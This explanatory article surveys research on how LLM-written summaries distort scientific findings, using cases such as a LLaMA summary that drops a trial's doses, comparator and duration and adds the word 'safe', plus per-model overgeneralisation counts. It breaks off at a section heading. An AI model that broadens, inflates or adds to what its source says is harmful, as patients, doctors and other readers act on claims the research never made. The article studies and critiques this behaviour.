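# How AI-written summaries distort scientific findings as they spread online

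## How a summary can change what a study found

Large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text to produce text, power chatbots and the AI answers that appear with search results. Many people now learn about scientific research through them, as when a patient asks about a drug or a student uploads a paper and asks for the main point. Any summary leaves out most of a paper, but an LLM's summary can also change the finding itself by applying it to a wider group of people, omitting the researchers' doubts, or adding a result that isn't in the paper.

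*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared thousands of LLM summaries with their source texts. One source was the abstract of a 2022 trial of dulaglutide, a weekly injection that lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. According to the abstract, dulaglutide at weekly doses of 0.75 mg or 1.5 mg "was superior to placebo in improving glycaemic control" over 26 weeks among young people with type 2 diabetes, whether or not they were also taking metformin (a standard diabetes tablet) or long-acting insulin. It had no effect on body-mass index. The summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B, tested in March 2025, was shorter and said that dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in youths with type 2 diabetes.

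The drug, the outcome and the broad patient group survived. These conditions did not:

- The dose. The investigators tested 0.75 mg and 1.5 mg a week. In the March 2026 US label, the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, 1.5 mg is the maximum for children, while adults may take up to 4.5 mg.
- The comparison. Participants on dulaglutide did better than participants on placebo. The investigators did not compare it with another diabetes drug, and "effective" leaves a reader to guess.
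- The period, which was 26 weeks. Type 2 diabetes usually lasts for life.
- The other treatment. Some participants were already taking metformin, with or without insulin.
- The result for BMI. Dulaglutide belongs to the GLP-1 receptor agonists, a class that many people know for weight loss, so a reader may well assume that it had an effect here too.
- The past tense. "Was superior" describes what happened to 154 trial participants. "Is effective" describes the drug, for anyone, now.

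The model also added the word "safe", which does not appear in the trial's conclusion. Elsewhere in the abstract, the authors reported more gastrointestinal side effects on dulaglutide than on placebo, and a safety profile consistent with the one in adults. A later review article, *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists for the Treatment of Type 2 Diabetes*, puts the rate of adverse events of any kind at 69% on placebo, 75% on the lower dose and 73% on the higher. The US label opens with a boxed warning that the drug causes thyroid tumours in rats, that nobody knows whether it does so in humans, and that people with a personal or family history of one type of thyroid cancer must not take it. A doctor could defend calling the drug safe for most young patients, but a parent who read only that word would have no reason to mention a family history of thyroid cancer.

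Peters and Chin-Yee quote the two conclusions but not the rest of the summary, so an earlier sentence may have kept some of these details. A reader in a hurry will still take away the conclusion.

### The basic terms

Most of what the model removed was the finding's scope, meaning the people, doses, comparisons, settings and period it applies to. The dulaglutide conclusion is a fairly pure example of lost scope because it had no hedges to remove. Hedges are words or phrases that mark doubt, such as "may", "suggests" or "cannot exclude".

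An overgeneralisation is a claim in a summary that is broader than the claim in its source. Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three forms: a shift to a generic (a statement about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "statins reduce heart attacks"), a shift from past to present tense, and a shift from describing a result to guiding action. For example, the AI model DeepSeek turned a report that a procedure on leg veins "was safe and could be performed successfully" into "a safe and effective treatment option". The phrase "treatment option" leans towards guiding action, and Peters and Chin-Yee classed the change as action-guiding.

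Certainty distortion occurs when a rewrite makes a claim sound more or less certain than the original did. Making it sound more certain is called certainty inflation. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from radiology. A chest X-ray report mentioned chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, paraphrased the sentence to say that the disease was the explanation.

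Misattribution means crediting a source with a claim it does not make, or does not make as strongly. The test for it, source support, is whether the cited source backs the sentence that cites it. Omission here means leaving out something a reader needs to judge or use the finding.

The pairs below come from an invented study of bright light for hospital staff on night shifts.

| Term | In the study | In the summary | The change |
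|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Bright light improved alertness in nurses and porters. | Bright light improved alertness in nurses. | The scope shrinks: porters are gone. |
| Hedge | Bright light may have improved alertness. | Bright light improved alertness. | "May have" is gone. |
| Generic | Bright light improved alertness in 60 nurses. | Bright light improves alertness. | No number, group or date remains. |
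| Overgeneralisation | Bright light improved alertness in night-shift nurses. | Bright light improved alertness in shift workers. | The group grows, without a generic. |
| Certainty distortion | Bright light improved alertness. | Bright light clearly improved alertness. | Confidence rises, though no hedge was there to lose. |
| Misattribution | We measured alertness but not errors. | The study found that bright light prevents errors. | The study contains no such result. |
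| Omission | Bright light improved alertness but gave nine nurses headaches. | Bright light improved alertness. | A harm is missing. |

The categories overlap. Dropping "may have" is also certainty inflation, and the generic in the table is also an overgeneralisation. But a generic is not always an overgeneralisation. If researchers wrote "bright light improves alertness" in their own paper, a summary that repeats the phrase does not broaden their claim.

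Every word of the summary in the omission pair is true, but it would still mislead a hospital manager who relied on it. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, suggests thinking of a related problem as a "weak hallucination", where the text contains no false facts but misrepresents the strength of the evidence.

Generics mislead less obviously, because readers interpret them differently. "People benefit from a Mediterranean diet" can mean some people, many or all. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people how widely various research conclusions applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Biomedical researchers rated the same generics about half a point lower than laypeople did, and psychologists about a third of a point lower. These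 gaps are modest, and they come from survey ratings rather than health decisions. Still, a specialist can approve a summary and pass on a sentence that the public will take more broadly.

### Faithfulness, truth and calibration

A summary is faithful if it agrees with its source, even if the source is wrong. If a trial report contains an arithmetic mistake, a faithful summary repeats it. Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries with the original texts, and did not assess whether the generalisations in those texts were justified.

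The dulaglutide sentence shows that a summary can be unfaithful to its source and still be roughly true. In November 2022, *CDTL Review and Division Summary Memo for Regulatory Action* (Archdeacon, 2022) relied on the same trial to recommend that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, approve dulaglutide for patients aged 10 and over. FDA reviewers had analysed the data and found that the drug lowered HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, by 1.19 percentage points more than placebo at the lower dose and 1.51 at the higher. They found no new safety problems. The model's "effective and safe" was therefore close to the regulator's own judgement. That does little to excuse the summary, because the regulator attached a maximum dose and a list of warnings to its approval, and a model that broadens claims in this way would do the same for a drug that later failed.

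Computer scientists had earlier encountered this distinction between unfaithful and false statements in news summaries. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) describe a model that summarised an article about Zac Goldsmith, a politician seeking to become mayor of London. In one sentence, the model correctly dated the election to 2016, though the article didn't give the year, and changed his name to "Zac Goldwin". Both additions were unfaithful to the article, but only the name was false. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept true additions where they improve the summary, but noted that researchers had reached no consensus on this.

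The standard used to check summaries can change which ones look better. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared human-written summaries with those of five LLMs. On science-news material, the human summaries scored below the models' average when checkers could use only the source document, but their scores recovered when checkers could also consult outside knowledge. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the human writers' habit of adding background that is true but absent from the paper. Checking against the source alone is right for a reader who wants to know what a particular trial found, but it is not enough for one deciding whether to take the drug.

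A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 15 models on 200 questions, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy did worse than a baseline built on calibrated random guessing. One possible explanation, from the position paper *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), is that a model's stated confidence is just more generated text, modelled on how people express confidence rather than on how often they turn out to be right.

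A model can summarize faithfully without being well calibrated. If a radiologist writes "possibly", the summary should include "possibly" or an equivalent, whatever probability the model would assign to the diagnosis. Belem and colleagues therefore distinguish the certainty a text expresses from both its truth and the calibration of the model that wrote it.

### How an LLM produces a summary

An LLM writes one word or part of a word at a time. It chooses each by computing what is likely to come next, based on its training, the user's request, any document in its input and the text it has produced so far. Most LLM summaries are abstractive, which means that the model condenses a text by rewriting it instead of copying out sentences. Unless a developer adds one, no separate step checks that the summary keeps the dose, the comparison and the time limit.

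LLaMA was given the dulaglutide abstract to summarise, much as a chatbot is when someone pastes in an abstract or uploads a paper. This kind of summary is the easiest to check because the reader has the source. But a model can also add information from its training, as the correct "2016" in the Goldsmith case shows. By the time LLaMA summarised the dulaglutide abstract, the FDA had approved the drug for children, and text about that approval was on the web. The phrase "safe and effective" may have come from that text or, equally, from a loose paraphrase of the abstract, and it is impossible to tell which from the output alone.

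AI search tools usually run a search, select pages and place passages from them in a model's input. The model then writes an answer, often with links. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, and *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes summarisation as a critical component of such systems. Retrieval can introduce new errors. The search may return a press release instead of the paper, and the model may merge two studies or link a sentence to a page that does not support it.

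A chatbot can also answer without a document, using what the model learned in training. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers so that the model predicts text well, and the model does not look up stored papers when it answers. What it can reproduce about a trial depends on what people wrote about it and which of those texts the developer collected. Thelwall notes that copyright and paywalls often keep full papers out of reach, so the training data may include only a study's abstract or a blog post about it. An answer produced this way has no particular source text to be faithful to, and any references in it are generated in the same way as the rest.

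### From the paper to the training corpus

A finding is usually rewritten several times before it reaches readers, first by the researchers themselves. Thelwall had GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, rate how strongly authors stated their main result in different sections of articles from eight journals. In six of the journals, the claims were on average weakest in the discussion section, where authors tend to set out their reservations, and stronger in the abstract. The result may not hold elsewhere, because one model did all the rating and one publisher owned all the journals. It still suggests that a model with access only to abstracts starts from a more confident version of the science.

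Press releases, news items, web pages and AI answers are all secondary text, meaning they report a study without being the study. The American Diabetes Association's press release on the dulaglutide trial, *Data Shows Potential Breakthrough Treatment Option for Glucose Management in Adolescents*, has a far bolder headline than anything in the trial's conclusion, but its body keeps both doses, the placebo comparison, the 26 weeks and the lack of effect on BMI. The manufacturer, Eli Lilly (2022), also put the doses, the comparison and the period in the opening sentence of its own release. The headline of the Medical Xpress news report, *Once-weekly dulaglutide ups glycemic control in youth with T2D* (2022), is a generic claim in the present tense, and an editor published it in June 2022, months before ChatGPT existed. The article itself quotes the trial's authors directly, including the comparison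 with placebo.

So people had already broadened this finding in their headlines, but they kept its conditions in the text below. An AI answer often lacks that fuller text. It may be a single paragraph drawn from the abstract, the press release, the news report or a mixture of them, and many readers will read no further.

A clinic may then paste the answer into a page of patient advice, or a website owner may publish hundreds of similar pages. LLaMA wrote the dulaglutide sentence for an experiment, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not track whether it was published online, so for that sentence these steps are only a possibility. Once such a page is online, an AI search tool can retrieve it as readily as the original abstract, and the next model then rewrites text that has already been rewritten. Researchers imitate this repeated rewriting with a transmission chain, an experiment in which each rewriter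 sees only the previous rewriter's output.

The page may also become part of the text used to train a model, since developers gather much of that text from the web. Recirculation occurs when published AI-written text becomes input to later AI writing, through either search or training. Training on this text raises concerns not only about individual claims but also about model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose variety and accuracy.

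## Four views of how serious the problem is

Few researchers dispute that LLM summaries sometimes omit a finding's conditions or uncertainty. Researchers disagree about how much this matters, partly because they judge the summaries by different standards. Some compare a summary with the original paper, some with what a person would have written, and some with what a particular reader needs to know. A fourth group considers the accuracy of the web as a whole rather than individual summaries.

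### A systematic bias

Peters and Chin-Yee argue that the errors are mostly overgeneralizations. If a model broadened and narrowed findings about equally often, a reader of hundreds of summaries would be wrong about particular studies but not about medicine in general. Most of the ten models they tested in 2024 and 2025 broadened findings more often than they narrowed them, and several did the same when retested. They call this "a strong bias" and warn of large-scale misinterpretation.

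They treat any broadening of a study's claim as a fault, because a person who asks only for a summary wants the claim the study made. They grant that general statements can make science easier to follow, and that the public reasonably wants to know what a result means for people now. But researchers may have kept a conclusion narrow because their evidence went no further, and the model has no extra evidence to support a broader one. They say that medical trainees and doctors who rely on such summaries may prescribe unsafe or inappropriate treatments.

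Belem and colleagues make a parallel case about confidence. Most of the five models in their main tests raised the certainty of a text more often than they lowered it. They want rewrites to be judged on "epistemic faithfulness", meaning whether they keep the original degree of certainty, as well as on factual accuracy. They worry about the effect on readers, citing research in which more confident model answers shifted people's beliefs further and led users to rely on the model too much.

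Neither team found the bias in every model. Summaries by the Claude models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, and two of the five models in the other study were roughly balanced on scientific sentences. Peters and Chin-Yee's human summaries were also a demanding comparison, since experts wrote them for other experts. They acknowledge that a university press office might exaggerate more.

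### Human exaggeration, and the choice between a summary and nothing

A defender of AI summaries can accept all of this and still argue that the human-written coverage people would otherwise read also distorts findings. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) cites several studies in which press releases tended to sensationalise the papers they announced. Belem and colleagues themselves cite earlier work suggesting that human-written media coverage inflates around 30% of scientific findings.

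Good lay summaries are also scarce. According to figures collected in *ReLay* (2026), medical writers spend an average of more than 165 minutes on each plain-language summary, and only 5.1% of leading health journals give written instructions for producing them. Drafting with an LLM cut the time by over 40%.

The most direct advocate of AI summaries is Markowitz (2024), in *From complexity to clarity*. He had GPT-4 write "significance statements", the short lay summaries that the journal *PNAS* prints with its papers, and gave 250 people a mixture of these and the researchers' own. Readers understood the GPT-4 versions better, most clearly when they restated the research in their own words. Two LLMs, one of them GPT-4, scored those restatements. On multiple-choice questions alone, the difference was not statistically significant. Markowitz drew those questions from the summaries, so a reader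 who understood an overbroad sentence could still score well. He also warns that the public may miss some nuance with simple summaries, especially if people read nothing else.

Stronger evidence comes from Cochrane, an organisation whose reviews pool the research on a medical question. *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker, 2025) reports a blinded randomised trial using 18 reviews. Assessors thought 64% of the ChatGPT summaries were good enough to submit, compared with 36% of the published human ones. Members of a Cochrane editorial group also judged whether the summaries sufficiently described the limitations of the evidence, which critics accuse models of leaving out. ChatGPT's summaries did so in 23 of 36 assessments, and the human ones in 13 of 36.

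The trial was small, and the two editorial assessors were co-authors. They awarded points for following Cochrane's guidance and did not check every sentence against the review. The prompt was also far from typical, because the team had refined it after early versions led ChatGPT to invent, omit or alter content. Models also do not always write plainly. In *Not too long do read* (2025), their very short summaries scored as harder to read than both the human summaries and the original abstracts.

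The best-known claim that models can summarise better than experts comes from *Clinical Text Summarization* (Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues, 2023). The team adapted eight LLMs to summarise radiology reports, patients' questions, progress notes and conversations between doctors and patients, either by training a model further on the task or by putting worked examples in its prompt. GPT-4, given as many examples as would fit, did best. Ten physicians compared its summaries with those of medical experts on three of the tasks. They judged the two equal in 45% of cases, preferred GPT-4's in 36% and the expert's in 19%. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2024 as *Adapted large language models can outperform medical experts in clinical text summarization*.

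In one example, a patient's message mentioned "diabetes and neuropathy" (nerve damage). GPT-4 repeated the phrase, but the human expert strengthened the claim by writing "diabetic neuropathy", which makes diabetes the cause. In another example, GPT-4 invented several diagnoses.

In *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues (2025) reviewed 30 studies, including the one by Van Veen and colleagues, and questioned whether that study had shown that models outperform experts. They argue that a summary is good only for a particular audience and purpose, and they found that just 16 of the 30 studies named an audience. Van Veen and colleagues had themselves listed as a limitation that they did not account for how much a good summary depends on its context.

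The Van Veen study barely overlaps with the study by Peters and Chin-Yee, who say their results challenge it. Van Veen measured physicians' preferences among summaries of patient records by a specially adapted model, while Peters and Chin-Yee counted changes of wording in summaries of published research by models without that adaptation. A radiology report describes one patient, so a summary of it cannot stretch a finding beyond a trial's population. GPT-4 is also several generations old. The Van Veen result is useful mainly as historical evidence that models do not inevitably lose context in every kind of summary.

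Two critics of AI summaries, Spitale and Germani (2026), state the "better than nothing" argument most plainly in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, and call it the strongest objection to their own position. The argument is that critics, themselves included, tend to compare an AI summary with what an expert would have written, when the reader's choice is often between that summary and reading nothing. In that case, even a summary that overstates a finding might be a gain.

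### Reuse for another purpose

Spitale and Germani think a summary can go wrong by answering one question well and then reaching someone who has a different one. They compare this to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, the source of their title, in which a supercomputer computes that the answer to life, the universe and everything is 42, but nobody remembers the question.

They set out the argument as a formula for the value of a summary of length L:

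V(L) = R(L) × U(L) / C(L)

- R(L), recovery, is how much of the source a reader can reconstruct from the summary. It rises steeply with the first words and then levels off.
- C(L), cost, is the attention the reader spends. It keeps rising with length.
- U(L), usability, is whether the reader can act on the text at all. It stays near 1 while the text includes the conditions that make its claims valid, and falls away below a threshold length, L*.

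Above L*, usability hardly changes, so value depends on recovery divided by cost. The last paragraphs of a long summary add little recovery but still take time to read, so cutting them raises the value. This is the usual case for summaries, and Spitale and Germani accept it. Below L*, usability falls sharply, and so does value.

The fall is sharp because, in their view, removing a claim's conditions turns it into a different claim rather than a weaker one. A doctor who needs to know the dose cannot use a summary that omits it, even if the summary keeps 80% of the original sentence.

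The threshold also depends on the reader's question. A researcher deciding whether to open the dulaglutide paper needs the topic and the direction of the result, while a doctor deciding what to prescribe needs the dose, the comparison and the period. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic, with losses measured in minutes.

| Length | R | C | U for researcher | V for researcher | U for doctor | V for doctor |
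|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 words | 0.90 | 2.0 | 1 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 100 words | 0.60 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.20 | 1 | 1.20 |
| 20 words | 0.20 | 0.1 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Of the three versions, the shortest is the best for the researcher and the worst for the doctor. An AI tool cannot determine the threshold without information about the reader. On this account, links to sources help by lowering L*, because readers can look up the missing conditions and the text can safely be shorter.

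The argument is conceptual, since Spitale and Germani fitted no data to the curve and did not measure L* for any reader. Length is also only a rough measure of whether a summary keeps the words that matter. Eli Lilly's press release kept the main conditions in a single sentence, while LLaMA's summary added the word "safe", which compression alone does not explain.

They accept the "better than nothing" objection for some tasks. Someone screening papers for a systematic review can work from a very short summary, and the physicians in the Van Veen study had the background to fill in gaps. They argue that research findings are different because the conditions are part of the finding, and even an informed reader cannot supply them. For example, a diabetes specialist could not guess that this trial lasted 26 weeks.

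That reply explains why a summary may be useless to some readers, but not why it would be worse than nothing. No term in the formula can be negative, so the value can't be either, and a summary that is even slightly usable has a higher value than an unread paper. To show that an overstated summary does harm, one would also have to consider what readers do after believing it. For example, a parent who trusts the word "safe" may be worse off than one who read nothing and asked the doctor.

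Spitale and Germani worry most about the later reuse of summaries made for screening. These summaries have no label giving their purpose. A researcher saves one in a reference manager or shares it in a chat, and eventually someone uses it in a grant proposal or a clinical guideline, where the missing conditions matter. The original use was correct, so Spitale and Germani argue that better models will not solve the problem and that scoring each summary against its source will not reveal it.

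They say this is a prediction, since nobody has yet followed a machine-written summary from its first use to its last. Their closest evidence is Greenberg's 2009 analysis of how papers cited a single scientific claim. Researchers had repeated findings without their conditions and cited hypotheses as if they were facts, and these distortions appeared in eight of nine funded grant applications. No LLM was involved, so the case also supports those who say that human science writing is no gold standard. Spitale and Germani expect AI to worsen the problem by adding volume and hiding where text came from. They cite a survey of 2,046 papers in medical education journals, of which 2.5% disclosed any use of AI and none explained how its output had been verified.

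### No measured rise in falsehoods online

In a survey reported in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026), most US adults agreed that they were seeing false information more often as AI content spread. The researchers then looked for this effect in archived web pages. They estimate that by mid-2025, AI had written or helped to write about 35% of newly published websites. Yet fact-checkers did not refute a larger share of claims in the months with more AI text. The correlation was slightly negative and not statistically significant (−0.19, p = 0.27).

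The range of ideas did narrow, and the tone became more cheerful. Dolezal and colleagues suggest that the more immediate danger is that readers will start to doubt everything they find online. People who rarely used AI were more likely than regular users to believe in its bad effects.

Another reason for calm is where the new text appears. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that about four-fifths of the growth in AI-generated text came from sites on the edge of the web, with few connections to well-linked ones. But sites with few links may still have many readers, and the paper also warns that AI-written text online increasingly shapes the style and norms of newer models.

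The fact-checking result is reassuring about plain falsehoods up to May 2025, but it is much less informative about distorted science. The checkers assessed specific facts, such as dates and statistics, and asked whether a claim was true, not whether it matched a particular study. A checker who looked up "dulaglutide is an effective and safe treatment option" would find the FDA's approval and might well mark the claim as supported. With only 33 monthly samples, the study could also have missed a modest rise in errors. Dolezal and colleagues call for research into whether accuracy falls as new models train on the output of old ones.

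### Where the views conflict

Most of these claims can be true at once. A model may broaden findings more than an expert would, yet still leave people better informed if they would otherwise have read nothing. A website can pass a fact-check while overstating every study it mentions. Spitale and Germani's prediction would hold even for an unbiased model, because a summary that omits the dose won't help a reader who later needs it.

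The views also conflict. If models overstate more than people do when both summarise the same studies, the fact that people exaggerate too is a poor defence of the models. Peters and Chin-Yee hope that developers will use benchmarks to build more accurate models, whereas Spitale and Germani think better models would not remove the main danger. Spitale and Germani also partly disagree with Belem and colleagues about the cause. They blame compression, but Belem and colleagues found that certainty changed in paraphrases too, and that differences in length did not fully explain the change.

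These disagreements turn on questions of fact:

1. Do AI summaries claim more than the studies they summarise, and more than human summaries of the same studies?
2. Does AI rewriting remove expressions of doubt, even when the text gets no shorter?
3. Do the sources cited in AI answers support them? Links can only rescue a short summary if they do.
4. Why do models overstate findings, and how much do prompts, settings and newer models help?
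5. Do errors build up when one AI summary becomes the source for the next? A bias in one direction suggests that they should.
6. How much AI-written science and health text do people actually encounter?
7. Do distorted summaries affect later models through their training data?
8. Which tests could detect the loss, given that a fact-check can miss an overbroad claim and a comparison with the source can miss a later misuse?

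## Whether AI summaries claim more than the studies and human summaries do

Most of the direct evidence on this question comes from Peters and Chin-Yee, who collected 4,900 summaries from ten LLMs and checked whether each claimed more than the text it summarised. They began with four models widely used in January 2024 and added six newer ones in March 2025.

Of the summaries, 4,300 were of 200 abstracts. Half of the abstracts came from four leading medical journals (*The Lancet*, *NEJM*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*) and half from journals with a broader scope, including *Nature* and *Science*. The other 600 summaries were of 100 full-length articles on clinical studies. *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, had published a short expert-written summary of each article, so the models' summaries could be compared with human summaries of the same studies.

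Two specialists in text analysis and science communication sorted every text into one of two classes. A text was "generalised" if any of its statements about results was a generic, used the present tense or recommended an action. Otherwise it was "restricted". A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, sorted 100 of them, and agreement was high (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95, on a scale where 1 is perfect). A generalised summary of a restricted source counted as an overgeneralisation. The paper has examples of each kind of shift:

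- To a generic. After hip or knee replacement for osteoarthritis, patients on aspirin had more symptomatic blood clots within 90 days than patients on enoxaparin, an injected anticoagulant. LLaMA 3.3 wrote that enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing such clots after these operations. The 90 days are gone, and so is the osteoarthritis.
- To the present tense. In one study, drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats of a certain kind than avoiding caffeine. In ChatGPT-3.5's summary, coffee "does not significantly increase" them.
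- To a recommendation. Researchers described their results as "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" for people who already had heart disease. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered" as a preferred approach for these patients.

Some of these judgements were fine ones. The Mediterranean diet researchers had very nearly made the recommendation themselves.

### Reading the odds ratios

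Peters and Chin-Yee give their main results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. In their counts for ChatGPT-4o, 20 of the 100 medical abstracts contained a generalised conclusion, compared with 65 of the model's 100 summaries of those abstracts. That is a little more than three times as many, but the odds rose from 0.25 (20 to 80) to 1.86 (65 to 35), and dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of 7.4. The published odds ratio for this model is higher, at about 9, because it comes from a regression that also covers other prompts and matches each summary to its own abstract.

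Across all ten models, the odds of a generalised conclusion were about twice as high in the AI summaries as in the original abstracts. The gap was wider for full articles, where the odds ratio was 6.72 compared with the articles themselves (95% confidence interval 4.22 to 10.71) and 4.85 compared with the expert summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch* (3.06 to 7.70). The expert summaries did not differ significantly from the articles.

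Raw counts for the expert summaries appear only in a chart, so this example uses an invented figure. If 40 of 100 expert summaries contained a generalised conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 76 of 100 AI summaries did, less than twice as many.

The 4.85 figure also averages models with very different results. Only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarised the full articles. Their odds ratios against the experts, converted from the regression table, were about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo when the researchers accessed it directly, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. The GPT-4 Turbo result (p = 0.017) did not meet the significance threshold of 0.0125 set for these tests. GPT-4 on the ChatGPT website summarised the same articles on three occasions, with odds ratios of about 3.5, 3.2 and 6.5.

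The Live Science news report *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* overstates the scope of the comparison with human experts. It says that versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than experts to oversimplify findings, in an analysis of 4,900 summaries. The comparison with experts covered only 600 summaries, none of them written by a Llama model. The loose phrase "times more likely" comes from the paper's abstract, but the abstract does not include Llama or the other 4,300 summaries in that comparison.

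### Older and newer models on the same abstracts

Peters and Chin-Yee also report that newer models tended to do worse than older ones. All ten models summarised the same 100 medical abstracts in response to a plain request for a summary, so this can be checked model by model. In the table below, the odds ratios are calculated directly from the counts. The p-values come from Peters and Chin-Yee's regression, which pools all their prompts and settings, so the two columns do not correspond exactly.

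| Text | Round | Generalised, out of 100 | Odds ratio against sources | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source abstracts | | 20 | | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Older | 34 | 2.1 | 0.058 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Older | 50 | 4.0 | <0.001 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | Older | 51 | 4.2 | <0.001 |
| Claude 2 | Older | 19 | 0.9 | 0.685 |
| ChatGPT-4o | Newer | 65 | 7.4 | <0.001 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | Newer | 41 | 2.8 | 0.047 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | Newer | 89 | 32.4 | <0.001 |
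| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Newer | 31 | 1.8 | 0.587 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Newer | 40 | 2.7 | 0.064 |
| DeepSeek | Newer | 46 | 3.4 | 0.008 |

LLaMA shows the clearest rise, from 51 generalised summaries to 89 with the same settings and the same kind of access. OpenAI's models rose from 34 to 50 to 65, then fell to 41 with ChatGPT-4.5, a research preview at the time. DeepSeek had no earlier version in the test, and its 46 is lower than two of the four older models' figures. On average, the older models produced 38.5 generalised summaries and the newer ones 52. Without the two LLaMA models, the averages are about 34 and 45. Newer models did worse overall, but a buyer in March 2025 could not have predicted a model's behaviour from its age. Part of the rise may also come from how the researchers accessed the models. They ran the older ones in this table at a known temperature (a setting for how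 random the output is) but used most of the newer ones through chat websites that do not disclose it.

None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the source abstracts in how often they generalised, and the authors suggest Claude for summarising science. Claude 2's results support this, with 19 generalised summaries against 20 generalised abstracts. But Claude's count rose with each version, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40, twice the number of generalised abstracts, so the suggestion is harder to justify for that model. ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41, and the authors list it among the six models that overgeneralised. Its p-value was below the conventional cut-off of 0.05, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was above it. The methods section sets a stricter cut-off of 0.025 for this analysis. If that applies to each model, ChatGPT-4.5's result is not significant either, and the list shrinks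 to five.

The evidence that models are biased towards broadening claims is stronger than the evidence for a trend over time. ChatGPT-4o broadened the claims of 48 of the 100 abstracts and narrowed those of 3. LLaMA 3.3 broadened 71 and narrowed 2, DeepSeek broadened 29 and narrowed 3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet broadened 22 and narrowed 2. Only Claude 2 narrowed more than it broadened, with 13 narrowed and 10 broadened out of the full set of 200 abstracts.

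### How much of the result is verb tense

Medical journals mostly report results in the past tense, as the authors note, and other journals often do not. This difference has a large effect on the scores. Of the 200 source abstracts, 108 contained a generalised conclusion before any model summarised them. Only 20 of those were medical, so the other 88 were among the 100 abstracts from *Nature*, *Science* and similar journals.

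This left the models little to broaden. Subtracting the medical counts in the same way gives 91 generalised summaries of those 100 abstracts for GPT-4 Turbo, 88 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 86 for Claude 2 and 83 for LLaMA 2. The last two counts are lower than the count for the abstracts themselves. The published counts include no tests of the newer models on these abstracts. The evidence of overgeneralisation therefore comes almost entirely from medical research, where the problem arguably matters most, and is weak evidence about how LLMs summarise physics or psychology.

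Tense explains even more of the score than this suggests. For the four older models, the paper breaks the overgeneralisations down by type in eight sets of results. In all eight, the number of overgeneralised summaries equals the number that changed from past to present tense. This is almost inevitable, because a generic is by definition in the present tense and a recommendation usually is. In practice, the headline score for these models counts summaries that gained a present-tense statement of a result.

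That change of tense may mean very little in everyday English. Someone who reads that a drug lowered blood pressure in a trial will often tell a friend that it lowers blood pressure, and the friend will not conclude that it works for everybody. But many of the shifts changed more than the tense. In summaries of the 200 abstracts, GPT-4 Turbo introduced 51 generics where the source had none, and LLaMA 2 introduced 53. A generic drops the particular group or number as well as the past tense, as in the enoxaparin example. The score cannot distinguish these losses from harmless rewording.

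Added recommendations, the most worrying kind of shift for a patient, were rare. When simply asked for a summary, each of the four older models added recommendations to 3 to 6 of its 200 summaries and removed them from 4 to 10, always removing more than it added. When the prompt warned against inaccuracies, the two GPT models added recommendations slightly more often than they removed them, but still in no more than 10 of 200 summaries.

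Another weakness is that a single broad sentence is enough to classify a whole summary as broad. A summary with one broad sentence out of ten scores the same as a summary with ten, and a longer summary has more chances to include one. The regressions controlled for prompt, temperature and retesting, but not length. Length is unlikely to explain the gap between abstracts and their summaries, since a summary is normally shorter than the abstract, but it could explain part of the gap between models and the experts at *NEJM Journal Watch*. On other material, Liu and colleagues found that models compressed their sources less than human writers did and so produced longer summaries.

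Peters and Chin-Yee defend the use of tense by arguing that a past-tense result refers to a particular sample, while the present tense extends it to people outside the study. They object even to broad claims that keep a "may" or a "suggests", because the hedge does not limit the claim to the people studied. Peters told Live Science that generalisation "can seem benign, or even helpful" until a reader notices that it has changed what the research meant.

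### Critics, and tests of newer models

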